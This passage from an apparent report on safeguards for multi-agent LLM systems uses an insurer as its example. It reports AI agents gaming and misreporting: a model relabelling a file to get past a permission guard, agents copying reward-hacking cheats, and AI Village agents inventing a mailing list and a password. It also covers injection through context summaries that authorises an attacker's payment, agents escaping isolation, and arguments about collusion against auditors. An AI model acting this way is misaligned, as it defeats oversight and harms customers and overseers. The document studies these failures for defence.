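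| Short written rule | The planner read a brief rule about transfers between organisations | 27 (7.0%) | 349 (90.9%) |
| Detailed written rule | The rule added that summarising or relabelling a file does not lift its restriction | 0 | 365 (95.1%) |
| Detailed rule and original permission | The planner also saw the permission the file started with | 7 (1.8%) | 359 (93.5%) |
| Local guard | Software checked the file's current permission | 22 (5.7%) | 358 (93.2%) |
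| Provenance guard | Software checked the original permission and any authorised change to it | 0 | 367 (95.6%) |

With no institution, the violation rate rose from zero at the lowest pressure to 20.8% at the highest. Because these planners did not know of any restriction, the increase reflects how attractive the outside route became, not how often models disobey a rule.

### Preventing attempts and blocking them

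No violations occurred under either the detailed written rule or the provenance guard. Planners that had read the detailed rule never attempted one, while planners under the provenance guard attempted one in 51 runs, and the guard blocked every attempt. In 44 of those runs, the planner then found a permitted way to finish the job, and in the other seven it did not finish.

This difference would matter most in an attack, which POLIS did not test. If a hidden instruction led the planner to ignore the written rule, the guard would still block the transfer, but the rule alone would not. The insurer should use both, because a clear rule leads to fewer attempts and a guard can stop the rest. It should also record blocked attempts, since a sudden increase may reveal an attack or a badly written instruction before any harm occurs.

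### Why the local guard failed

All 22 violations under the local guard occurred in the scenarios where an ordinary change could make a transfer look permitted. The system kept two permissions for each file, the original and a visible one that the agents used. Relabelling a file could change its visible permission to "allowed" while the original still prohibited the transfer. The local guard checked only the visible permission, so it let the file through.

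In one run, DeepSeek V3.2 recognised that the current permission blocked the more valuable outside route. It relabelled the file, which changed the visible permission, and then sent the file to Beta. Its instructions revealed that the guard checked the visible permission but did not suggest looking for a loophole. DeepSeek committed 18 of the 22 violations and Mistral committed the other four.

The provenance guard allowed no violations in the same 96 runs of this kind of scenario. It ignored the new label because relabelling was not an authorised way to change the permission. It did accept both Alpha's approval and authorised sanitisation, so files could still leave legitimately.

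Abdullah X built the flaw into the local guard on purpose, so the 22 violations show that some models will find and use such a gap, but they do not measure how common the gap is in real systems. In a smaller test of the most difficult cases with three other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, the local guard allowed violations in 13.9% of runs, while the detailed rule and the provenance guard again allowed none.

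### What POLIS leaves open

The experiment represents three agents, but only the planner makes decisions. Once the planner delegates the job to a suitable specialist, software marks the job complete. POLIS therefore tests whether a planner respects a restriction, not whether a receiving agent would become a confused deputy. The models in the main experiment were also small or are now old, and zero violations in 384 runs do not prove the true rate is zero.

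The result also does not show that written rules are better than code, because the two conditions differed both in the information given to the planner and in how the system enforced the rule. The detailed rule included an explanation that relabelling leaves the restriction in place, while the instructions for the local guard did not.

A separate POLIS test found that showing agents a limit can change their behaviour even when the limit stays the same. Four agents shared computing capacity, and software capped each request at 30 units. The test counted how often agents that needed less than 30 requested exactly 30. When these agents pursued their own payoff, none of 256 requests was for exactly 30 with the cap hidden, compared with seven with it visible. When they pursued the group's total payoff, the number rose from two with the cap hidden to 16 with it visible. Telling agents to request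 only what they needed reduced the number to zero in both cases.

### Rules for passing on permissions

Permissions should narrow at each handoff and widen only through an event that the insurer recognises. Software should check them again at every consequential act.

Reid and colleagues recommend giving each agent only the permissions its task requires. If the assessor asks another agent for the price of a car door, that agent needs the price list but not the claim file. However, agents may be poor at deciding which permissions to pass on. Xu and colleagues tested a design in which each agent could pass on its own permissions or a narrower set. The design prevented every reserved action but blocked up to 54.5% of the tool calls the tasks required, because agents could not foresee what later agents would need.

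Checking every call against rules drawn directly from the user's original request worked better. This blocked at most 3.5% of the required calls, though it did not stop every reserved action. The test automatically approved all requests for confirmation, so a person reading them might have stopped more of these actions. Because most claims follow a standard procedure, the insurer's developers can set each role's permissions in advance and have the guard check the original instruction.

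An approval can also go out of date between the decision and the act. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories about three agent products. In 12, the approval did not cover what the agent did, and in the other five, the facts behind the approval had changed. Suppose a manager at the insurer approves a payment of 12,000 dollars on Monday, and the repairer reduces the bill to 9,000 on Tuesday. If the payment agent relies on Monday's approval, it will overpay. The guard should therefore confirm, just before the money leaves, that a current approval covers this exact payment.

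If the software cannot determine what an agent may do, it should refuse the action. Tallam describes a commercial platform that failed to link a user's session to one workspace and silently gave the session wider access. Its developers fixed this by making the software reject requests from sessions it cannot link to one workspace.

A guard can enforce these checks even when agents ignore them. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* that two models requested a protected action in 52% and 54% of trials where the approval was invalid. The guard blocked all of these requests. But if any two of three managers can approve a payment, an attacker who controls two of them can still get a false claim paid. If the managers share a login, controlling one may be enough.

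### When a summary grants permission

Permissions can widen without anyone deciding that they should. In another simulation by Ma and colleagues, a finance manager privately favoured an 18% discount, but the pricing committee had not considered it. Agents turned the discussion into summaries, a customer record and an email to the customer. In 38 of 150 runs, the email misstated the discount's status, for example by calling it approved. The error often began in the customer record, because none of the four options in its status field meant informal support from one manager.

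Some systems set an agent's permissions by reading the user's latest message. When a conversation becomes too long, a model replaces the earlier part with a summary. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) shows how that summary can lead such a system to authorise an attacker's payment. The researchers recorded 1,108 automatic summaries in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and the agents inserted every one as if the user had written it.

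In one example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March, and a transaction record contains an instruction to pay an attacker. The system blocks the payment because the user asked only a question. A summary then lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. When the system next sets permissions, it treats the summary as the user's request and permits the payment.

Better detection cannot fully solve this problem if the system sees only text. Let p₁ be the probability that it accepts a payment to an account named in a genuine record, and p₂ the probability that it accepts one to an account in a forged record. Fei and colleagues prove that:

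p₁ − p₂ ≤ d

Here d measures how much the two kinds of text differ. It is 0 if they are statistically identical and 1 if a perfect reader could always tell them apart. The system decides from the text alone, so it can treat the records differently only to the extent that their text differs. If an attacker imitates genuine records perfectly, the system must accept the imitations as often as the genuine records.

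The solution is to record who wrote each message. In Fei and colleagues' proposed design, software authenticates the user's messages when they arrive and uses only those messages to set permissions. The agent can still read the summary. In 40 runs with an attack, none of the attacker's actions succeeded.

### The medical report

Suppose a customer injured in a car crash claims for lost earnings. The insurer has a medical report, marked "internal only", that records the customer's broken wrist, the eight weeks of work they will miss and their history of depression. The insurer wants an opinion from an assessor, a doctor at another firm.

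The intake agent summarises the report and saves the summary as a new file. New files have no restriction unless an agent adds one, and the intake agent does not add one. The assessor agent cannot send email outside the company, so it asks a correspondence agent to send the summary to the doctor. The correspondence agent has permission to send email and treats the request as approved. A guard checks the attached file, finds no restriction and allows the email to be sent.

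The summary left out the restriction, and the correspondence agent then became a confused deputy. No attacker took part, and no agent knowingly broke a rule.

With a provenance guard, the summary's record lists the medical report as its source. The guard finds that the report is for internal use and blocks the email. The assessor agent can then ask the claims manager for approval. It could also use a form the insurer has authorised for outside opinions, which includes the wrist injury and the weeks off work but leaves out the depression. The approval record should list the information, the recipient and an expiry date. The guard should check the approval again just before the email is sent, in case the manager has withdrawn it.

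The assessor agent could still bypass the guard by typing the diagnosis into an email without attaching the summary. Data tags like CaMeL's could prevent this but might also block harmless letters, such as one that only asks for the doctor's fee.

Permitted documents can also reveal a secret when an agent combines them. The insurer might allow the doctor to see a pharmacy receipt and a list of appointments, which together suggest the depression that the form leaves out. Tallam considers the general problem unsolved, though a system can prohibit particular combinations. For sensitive medical claims, the insurer should also have a person review everything about to go to the doctor, together with what the agents have already sent.

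## Stopping errors and cheating from spreading between agents

A guard can keep a medical report from going to the wrong person, but it cannot detect a wrong diagnosis in the report. Each of the insurer's agents relies on what earlier agents recorded, so one early mistake can pass through every later step. Agents can also copy one another's behaviour, including cheating.

### How errors add up in a chain

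Suppose a claim goes through five steps, each of which is right 98% of the time. If errors are independent and never corrected, and a single error makes the final result wrong, the chain is right 0.98⁵ = 90.4% of the time. Out of 10,000 claims, about 961 end up wrong.

If the insurer adds a final check that catches and corrects 80% of the wrong results, 192 wrong results remain and 98.1% of all results are correct. Improving the accuracy of all five steps from 98% to 99% instead would help less, raising the share of correct results to 95.1%.

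The check will also sometimes flag a correct result. With a false alarm rate of 5%, it would flag 452 correct results along with the 769 wrong ones. If a person reviews each of these and always decides correctly, the system is still right 98.1% of the time, but 452 customers wait unnecessarily. If an agent instead changes every flagged result, fixing the wrong ones but also spoiling the correct ones, the system is right only 93.6% of the time. Above a false alarm rate of about 8.5%, this automatic version would spoil more results than it fixes.

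The insurer could instead check after every step. Five checks that each catch 80% of the errors at their step give almost the same accuracy, 98.0%, and keep later agents from working with a false figure. But if each check has a 5% false alarm rate, about 23% of faultless claims will set off at least one alarm. Early checks therefore make most sense where software can do them with almost no false alarms, such as confirming that the loss happened while the policy was in force.

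### Whether later agents correct earlier mistakes

Later agents sometimes correct an earlier mistake and sometimes spoil a right answer. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) measured both in a chain of three agents. A planner proposed an answer, an executor worked through the problem after seeing that answer, and a critic could revise the result. The study tested eight combinations of three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on 673 multiple-choice questions.

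The planner's error rate was the strongest predictor of failure. Barrak reports that executors and critics repaired an error in only 1.3% to 10.0% of cases, depending on the model and role, and made a right answer wrong in 0.25% to 1.9%. The repair rates appear to be shares of all questions, including those with nothing to repair, so they understate how often errors were repaired. The table gives a clearer picture by comparing the first and final answers for the chains that began with GPT-4o, the weakest planner.

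| Questions | First answers wrong | Final answers wrong when GPT-4o filled all three roles | Final answers wrong when Claude and then Gemini followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.8% |
| Logic | 28.6% | 28.6% | 19.4% |
| School exams | 40.5% | 22.8% | 9.1% |

On two of the three sets, adding two more copies of GPT-4o made no overall difference, while adding different models corrected many of the errors. This fits the evidence that copies of a model share mistakes. But Gemini was also by far the strongest of the three models, so its skill may explain more of the improvement than its independence does.

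Later agents can also make an answer better supported without making it more accurate. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had agents revise one another's answers in 500 chains covering ten subjects. In chains of three, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last, but factual accuracy slipped from 0.789 to 0.769. An insurer that asked several agents to polish a claim report might therefore get one with fewer invented details but lose some true ones.

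### What goes missing at a handoff

An agent can do its own part correctly and still cause a failure by passing on too little information. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published MAST, a catalogue of 14 ways multi-agent systems fail. According to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), they drew it from more than 1,600 records of agents at work in seven software frameworks. Reid and colleagues attribute roughly one in three failures to miscoordination. In these cases, agents withheld information, failed to ask for clarification, strayed from the task or acted against their own reasoning.

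That share may not hold for agents with different owners. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that MAST came from systems whose agents shared an orchestrator and a workspace. Agents that each keep their own records have no shared conversation history to lose, but separate principals and private information create failures that MAST does not include. MAST is therefore a better guide to the insurer's own agents than to their dealings with a repairer's agent.

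Reid and colleagues give an example in which an accurate but incomplete summary leads to an error. A contractor asks a company's chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes on a summary that leaves out the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

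Their remedy is a structured handoff, in which agents fill in a form with fixed fields instead of writing free text. The booking agent would find the airport and class fields empty, then stop and ask. At the insurer, an empty sales tax field would prevent the next agent from guessing whether a repair quote includes tax.

Reid and colleagues consider structured handoffs one of the most valuable technical measures, but Barrak's evidence for them is weaker than it first appears. Barrak compared simple chains with ones that passed work on in a consistent format and tracked errors at each step. With Claude in all three roles, accuracy on the programming questions rose from 61.4% to 97.6%. But Claude as planner was already right on 96.1% before any handoff, compared with 53.5% when it answered without a chain, so most of the gain probably came from how Barrak set the planner's task. On the logic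 questions, the structured format changed accuracy by between -0.1 and +3.8 points. These chains also cost two to three times as much as a single model and took roughly eight to ten times as long.

### How a requirement turns into a remark

A handoff note can mention a problem but understate how serious it is. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer that finds that a document needs security approval before anyone sends it to a vendor. The handoff note mentions the missing approval but calls it a formality. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and tries to send the document anyway. This could happen even if the file's permission label stayed intact, because the error is in how the note describes the reviewer's finding.

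The researchers ran 1,296 trials in which a reviewer had correctly identified such an obstacle. When the next agent received the finding unchanged, it never chose a forbidden action. After repeated summarising, 97.2% of the notes no longer described the obstacle as binding, and the next agent chose a forbidden action in 31.9% of trials. When the notes left the obstacle for somebody else to deal with, fewer of them (76.7%) stopped describing it as binding, but the next agent chose a forbidden action more often (60.8%).

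Sun and colleagues then repaired 64 weakened notes by adding four pieces of information. If the insurer could not pay a claim because an inspection was missing, the four entries might be:

- **Status:** stop, do not pay.
- **Missing condition:** the surveyor's inspection report.
- **Who can resolve it:** the claims manager.
- **What to do meanwhile:** ask the surveyor for a date.

The repair reduced forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. Of its four entries, the instruction to stop mattered most. Agents chose a forbidden action in 7.0% of runs without it, and in none when any one of the other three was left out. The tasks were artificial, and the researchers told the acting agent to trust the note and not to treat mere caveats as binding. The results therefore show that wording can remove a requirement, but they don't measure how often this happens in offices.

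Telling the acting agent to check whether it had authorisation worked almost as well, reducing forbidden actions to 1.6%. But about 95% of the notes were still defective, so any later agent that read them without making the same check could repeat the mistake. An insurer that checked only whether each payment was right would not notice the defective notes.

### The mailing list that never existed

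Errors can last much longer when agents save them in shared files and memory. A well-documented case comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies pursue open-ended goals. Each agent has its own computer, a memory that lasts between sessions and access to a group chat. In spring 2025, four agents were organising an event in San Francisco to celebrate a story they had written. One ran on OpenAI's o3, two on Anthropic's Claude and one on Google's Gemini.

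AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* recounts that o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". All four agents then spent more than eight hours each over four days trying to recover the list, although several people told them it had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the helpdesk.

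It is not clear why the belief was so persistent. Reid and colleagues emphasise the file, which each agent took as proof that the list was real. The project's own account stresses memory, because the other agents tended to accept o3's statements and save them as facts. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, blames agents' tendency to agree with one another. All three probably contributed, but nobody has rerun the event without the file or the memory. According to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline written by Claude that warns it may contain mistakes, o3 also reported digital fingerprints for files that were not there.

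Using models from three companies did not prevent the failure. Newer models may be less likely to start such a failure. Tekofsky reports that GPT-5.2 had not made up resources the way o3 had, and the project eventually removed o3 for repeatedly spreading false information. Tekofsky also says the Village shows what can happen, not how often it happens.

### Drift in shared records

Reid and colleagues call the wider problem shared-understanding drift. The records, terms and conventions that agents rely on gradually depart from the facts, even though each agent reasons sensibly from the information it has. Drift can begin with a made-up fact, like the mailing list, or with many small reinterpretations of a task.

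Summaries make errors harder to correct. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains that an agent can often catch a false memory during a session by looking at its action log. After several rounds of summarising, only the conclusion remains, and the next agent has no evidence to check it against.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model how a false claim spreads when agents reuse one another's messages. Suppose each agent reads k others. In each round, an agent adopts the claim from any one of them that holds it with probability β, and an agent that already holds the claim drops it with probability δ. While only a small share s of the agents hold the claim, the share in the next round is approximately:

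(1 − δ + βk) × s

The claim therefore spreads if βk is greater than δ. In less regular networks, a measure of how densely the agents are connected replaces k. Xie and colleagues planted false claims in several arrangements of agents and fitted the model to the results. For agents that communicated without a central coordinator, β was 0.37 and δ was 0.025. If each agent read three others, the share of agents holding the claim would at first roughly double every round. Even if each agent read only one other, δ would have to be more than 0.37 to stop the claim from spreading.

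The insurer can lower β by making it obvious which records nobody has confirmed. Tekofsky reports that when o3 could not find real data in the AI Village, it often produced a plausible placeholder and later forgot that it had made it up. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes o3 inventing a name and password when it got stuck creating a Twitter account.

Suppose the intake agent cannot find a repairer's invoice and enters 4,000 dollars as a guess. If the field contains only the number, the assessor will probably treat it as the invoice total. Software could instead attach a source and a status to every entry:

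| Entry | Source | Status | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in force on the date of loss | Policy database | Verified | Any step |
| Repair cost of 4,000 dollars | Intake agent's guess from photographs | Generated | Choosing an inspector, but not paying the claim |
| Repairer's invoice | None | Missing | None until the repairer sends it |

Only software that has checked the source should be able to mark an entry as verified. Otherwise an agent could mark its own guess as verified, or count another agent's agreement as confirmation. A total based on a guess must also be labeled as generated, just as CaMeL's tags carry over to values computed from tagged data.

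Xie and colleagues tested a related defence, which traces how claims pass between agents and intervenes when a false one starts to spread. It kept the planted error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. Reid and colleagues also recommend periodically checking shared facts against an outside source. For example, the insurer might confirm standard prices with its repairers every month, because even a correctly verified price goes out of date.

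### How one accepted cheat spreads

A shared record can spread bad behaviour as well as false facts. One example is reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how it spreads, with 20,111 agents and designs fixed in advance. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test had a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could cheat by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass.

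Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated in 7% of cases when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 that shared a file of everyone's previous submissions. Software labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it failed. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, adding one accepted cheat to the file raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%.

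Cheating also began without an example. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions explaining that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents that worked alone and received that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty file and no such sentence.

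Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so an insurer should not assume that one company's models are safe in every setting.

### Why rejecting the cheat is not enough

Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. After seeing the cheats in the file, nearly all labelled "rejected", 59 of 172 agents (34%) still cheated. In another, copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line stated that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater.

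Vaid offers two explanations that could both be true. An "accepted" label acts as permission, and the code itself shows how to pass a test that honest work fails. Rejection removes the permission but leaves the method visible. Vaid did not test whether deleting the rejected code would stop the copying, though the second explanation suggests it would help.

A general disclaimer that the file merely described what teammates had done lowered copying among GPT-4.1 agents only from 86% to 80%. Adding a note that the test was faulty lowered it to 44%, though gpt-5.6-luna still copied the cheat in 81% of cases. The insurer's software should therefore enforce its status labels, for example by blocking payments based on a generated figure.

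Warnings from honest agents worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. When the cheat had no label, a message in the team chat naming the faulty test and the rule reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 of 84. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated despite a warning. A note in the file of submissions, instead of the chat, made almost no difference.

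### Cheating in networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread from one agent. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents always submitted honest code, and no submission was labelled.

When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings, the share was 12% at that point. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Some of the cheating may have had another cause. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail the test was enough to make 14% of agents cheat.

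The habit did not last in these networks, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. But in a smaller experiment with an accepted cheat, 70% of agents that had seen the cheat also cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting a new agent for each claim should therefore limit how far a bad habit carries over, although an agent that can read old files can still learn from them.

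All the tasks were programming problems that no agent could complete honestly, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But a similar cheat spread without being planted in a Google DeepMind experiment described by the newsletter Import AI (2026), in which 100 agents worked on 71 open mathematical problems. One agent found a flaw in the evaluation system, and the trick spread through a library of successful submissions and then through messages. Other agents objected, and they had a tool for reporting grievances, but nobody was actively monitoring it.

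The insurer could create the same conditions by accident. Its software might reject any completed assessment that lacks an inspection number, even though some small claims are never inspected. One assessor might enter "0000" to get its assessment accepted, and others that look up similar claims might copy it. The number would soon stop being evidence of an inspection. The insurer should give agents an honest option, such as "no inspection, refer to a person", and make sure that someone reads their reports of broken rules. It should also keep rejected files out of the examples that agents consult.

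### Checking the result against the original request

A system can fail to do what the customer asked even if every agent completes its part correctly. Suppose a customer claims for a flooded floor and a ruined freezer, but the intake agent records only the floor. The assessor values the floor correctly, the payment agent sends the right amount for it, and the customer gets nothing for the freezer. Checks that compare each step with the one before it would find nothing wrong after intake.

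Reid and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the final result with the user's original task. The insurer's auditor should start from the customer's letter, list every request in it, and check that each has a decision. The evidence for this remedy is mostly indirect. Barrak's results show how much can depend on the first step, but no experiment described here isolates the effect of returning to the original request.

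Agents may try to cheat the final check too. Vaid suggests labelling work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see. For example, the insurer might have software check the inspection number against the surveyor's own records, which the assessor cannot read or change. The system should also wait for this check before it shows the claim to other agents as a completed example.

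### Returning to a known good state

Once the insurer finds an error, correcting the original entry may not be enough. A false repair price could already appear in several assessments, a summary and the memory of an agent that will handle later claims. In the AI Village, people repeatedly corrected the agents, but the agents returned to the belief they had saved.

Reid and colleagues recommend saving checkpoints during long tasks so that the system can roll back to a state from before the error. The insurer has to restore the agents' memories and working files as well as the claim records. Restoring a checkpoint made after the false price entered the system would bring the price back, so the insurer needs to know when it first appeared and which later results depend on it. The source attached to each entry lets software trace both, reopen the affected claims and leave the others alone.

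There is little direct evidence for rollback among language-model agents. Vaid's audit experiment suggests that announcing a reversal is a poor substitute for rollback, because most agents copied the cheat even after the announcement. Restoring an earlier state would remove the example of the cheat as well as its approval.

Restoring a checkpoint cannot undo a payment or take back a letter that a customer has already read. The insurer should therefore complete the final check and then save a checkpoint just before each payment. If the repair price later turns out to be false, the insurer can reopen the unpaid claims automatically, but a person will have to contact the customers it has already paid.

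## Preventing collusion between agents

Collusion is coordination among agents that defeats the purpose of keeping them apart. It differs from imitation, as when an agent copies a cheat from a shared file, and from similar mistakes, as when two agents misread a policy in the same way. It does not require a secret message or even an agreement. Suppose the insurer scores both its assessor and its auditor by how many claims they close, and shows them their scores. The auditor closes more claims if it stops objecting, and the assessor closes more if it approves the kinds of claim that the auditor lets through. After a few hundred claims, they could settle into a routine in which neither checks much, without discussing it.

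If capable agents will always collude, adding an auditor achieves little. Researchers disagree about whether they will.

### Six conditions

A common objection to using very advanced AI systems to check one another is that they would collude to deceive people. Drexler answered this objection in *Reframing Superintelligence*, arguing that designers can prevent collusion, and restated the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). He accepts that each system might be untrustworthy, but argues that whether they can collude depends on six conditions, most of which designers control.

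| Condition | Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | Present systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Few agents | Many agents | Often a handful |
| Effect of one defector | A plot that succeeds without everyone | A plot that fails unless everyone joins | Depends on whether one agent can stop the action |
| Similarity | Shared histories and aims | Different histories and opposed aims | Often copies of one model |
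| Communication | Any agent able to reach any other | A few narrow channels | Often a shared conversation or workspace |
| Repetition | Repeated decisions that others can see | Single decisions that others can hardly see | Repeated where agents keep memories or read old files |
| Shared knowledge | Everyone aware of all this | Agents unaware of the wider situation | Much of the same training text |

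Drexler thinks designers have ordinary reasons to choose the conditions that make collusion harder. Competing proposals lead to better answers, and varied critics find more faults. Restricting which agents can contact each other prevents unwanted dependencies. A fixed model that handles each problem without memory of earlier ones gives stable results, and it also replaces a long relationship between agents with a series of single decisions.

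### How present systems compare

The risk of collusion depends less on the number of agents than on how many of them a plot needs. When Drexler presented his argument online in 2022, one commenter objected that dictators keep their inner circles small because plotters in a large circle can more easily gather enough support for a coup. Drexler replied that defectors make large conspiracies harder even among people. Both can be right, because a coup needs support from only part of the circle but stays secret only if everyone who knows about it keeps quiet.

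Suppose each of ten agents has an independent 90% chance of joining a plot. All ten would join only 35% of the time, but at least six, a majority, would join 99.8% of the time. Ten agents that can each stop a payment are therefore a much better defence than ten that decide by majority vote. The insurer's auditor can stop a payment alone, which is the right arrangement, but the insurer has only one auditor, so a plot would need to win over only that one.

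This calculation does not work for copies of one model, because they do not decide independently. If a copy expects the others to reason exactly as it does, it has no reason to expect to gain by defecting alone. Adam Jermyn, who also took part in the discussion, thought copies were reasonably likely to collude and knew of no way to prevent it.

Drexler agreed that some designs must treat several copies as a single source of information. He also suggested limits that would work even on copies. Without a channel between them, copies cannot coordinate on anything that requires new shared information, and without a common clock they cannot synchronize their actions. An auditor could restart a copy from a saved point many times, changing the situation slightly each time to see when its answers change. Many present systems, such as the one Waites built, do not even take the first step of using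 different models.

Systems like CaMeL offer narrow channels, but Jermyn doubted that developers could meaningfully restrict communication between models deployed on the internet. The OpenAI agents that got around their isolation in July 2026 coordinated through shared infrastructure, according to Greenblatt (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Some agents refused to take part, but this did not stop the others. Reading agents' messages is not a complete safeguard either, because, as Drexler warns, people cannot necessarily interpret messages written in ordinary language.

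The insurer can make each decision close to a one-off by starting a new context for each claim and denying agents access to old files. This prevents a routine from developing, but it would not help if the models already tended to favour the same false claims.

The last condition is the hardest to meet with language models, because developers train them on much of the same public text. Jermyn raised this problem too. Drexler answered that shared training text removes only one of six obstacles to collusion, and only for some models.

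### The case that abler agents would collude anyway

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the opposing argument in the same discussion. Suppose 20 systems are far more intelligent than the people who built them, and all 20 would do better if they all cooperated than if they all defected. Yudkowsky thinks it is hubris to expect that people could set things up so that the systems defect. The systems might find a strategy their designers had not considered.

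An obvious weakness of a plot is that one system might gain by exposing the rest. Another commenter argued that people would stop using any model they caught deceiving them, so a single honest system could survive while the others did not. Yudkowsky answered that each system could predict the others' likely reasoning and then cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return. The systems might not need to exchange any messages. People could not join in, because they could not predict the systems well enough.

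A simple calculation shows where the two arguments meet. Suppose a system gains g if the plot succeeds, loses L if it fails, and earns r by reporting the plot. If p is the probability that the plot succeeds, a system that cares only about its own payoff joins when:

p × g − (1 − p) × L > r

This is the same as:

p > (r + L) / (g + L)

If g and L are both 10 and r is 2, the system joins only if it thinks success is more than 60% likely. If the plot needs all 19 of the other systems, and each decides independently, each must be at least 97.3% likely to join. Drexler's conditions make it hard for a system to be that confident. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent systems to be that confident anyway, because their decisions would not be independent.

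Yudkowsky accepted that developers might keep weaker systems from cooperating but, like Soares, doubted that such systems could do enough to protect the world from stronger ones built soon afterwards. Drexler replied that systems with limited tasks could still excel at engineering, planning and simulated attacks, and that people could use them to build defences before a hostile system appeared.

Yudkowsky also thought it dangerous to build AIs that look for one another's deceptions, because they would have to think about minds and deceit. He would prefer a system that thinks only about one engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts thinking about minds. The insurer cannot use such a system, because its auditor has to consider whether someone is lying.

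### What divides the two sides

Part of the disagreement is about what kind of systems people will build. Yudkowsky's argument depends on systems having goals they can advance by cooperating. Drexler prefers to speak of systems that perform tasks "at a superintelligent level", and thinks these need not have lasting goals of their own. The more memory and long-term responsibility an agent has, the less it resembles the systems Drexler has in mind.

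Commenters disagreed about whether AIs would have more in common with one another than with people. One argued that AIs with unrelated goals would have no more reason to side with one another than with humans, and that partly trustworthy ones might form a coalition with humans. Another, TekhneMakre, replied that two AIs with different goals might both rather remove human control and toss a coin for the future than leave people time to switch them both off. Yudkowsky thought that at least one of two AIs with exactly opposite goals might have a reason to defect, but that present training methods are far too imprecise to produce such a pair.

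They also disagree about who has to prove what. Drexler claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so an example of one that fails does not refute him. He thinks dismissing the whole approach would require "something like a theorem". Yudkowsky did not expect a formal proof and conceded that some possible group of 20 superintelligences would include a defector. Jermyn found Drexler's standard unhelpful because researchers have to choose the approaches most likely to work. Jermyn's point matters more to anyone building a system. The insurer, for example, gains little from knowing that a safe arrangement exists if its own is unsafe.

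Researchers could gather evidence on these premises by offering agents a reward for reporting a plot, then varying the number of agents, the channels between them and whether they are copies of one another. Yudkowsky's argument would become more persuasive if stronger models reported less often, or coordinated more often without a channel. Drexler's would gain support if reporting remained common as models improved.

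Good behaviour in such a test would still be ambiguous. Vladimir Nesov, another participant, pointed out that a very capable system might give no sign of how it would behave in different circumstances, so he thought AI systems checking one another would need tools to examine a model's internal workings, just as people do.

### A public graph of rules and sanctions

Drexler's conditions make collusion difficult to organise. Another approach is to make it unprofitable. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, propose rules that software enforces from outside the agents, so that compliance does not depend on their good intentions. The design has three parts:

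- **The governance graph** sets out the states an agent can be in and the permitted transitions between them. An agent might go from active to warned, then to fined and then to suspended, with routes back to active after good behaviour. Each transition has a trigger and a waiting period before it can happen again.
- **The manifest** is a public, machine-readable statement of the rules. Each rule specifies who must follow it, what they must or must not do, when it applies and what happens if they break it.
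- **The governance engine** enforces the rules. One component, the Oracle, looks for violations in public records such as logs of actions. Another, the Controller, imposes the sanctions.

Written instructions to a model usually omit the consequence of breaking them. People often obey such instructions anyway out of conscience or concern for their reputation, but Pierucci and colleagues think AI systems may lack any reliable equivalent.

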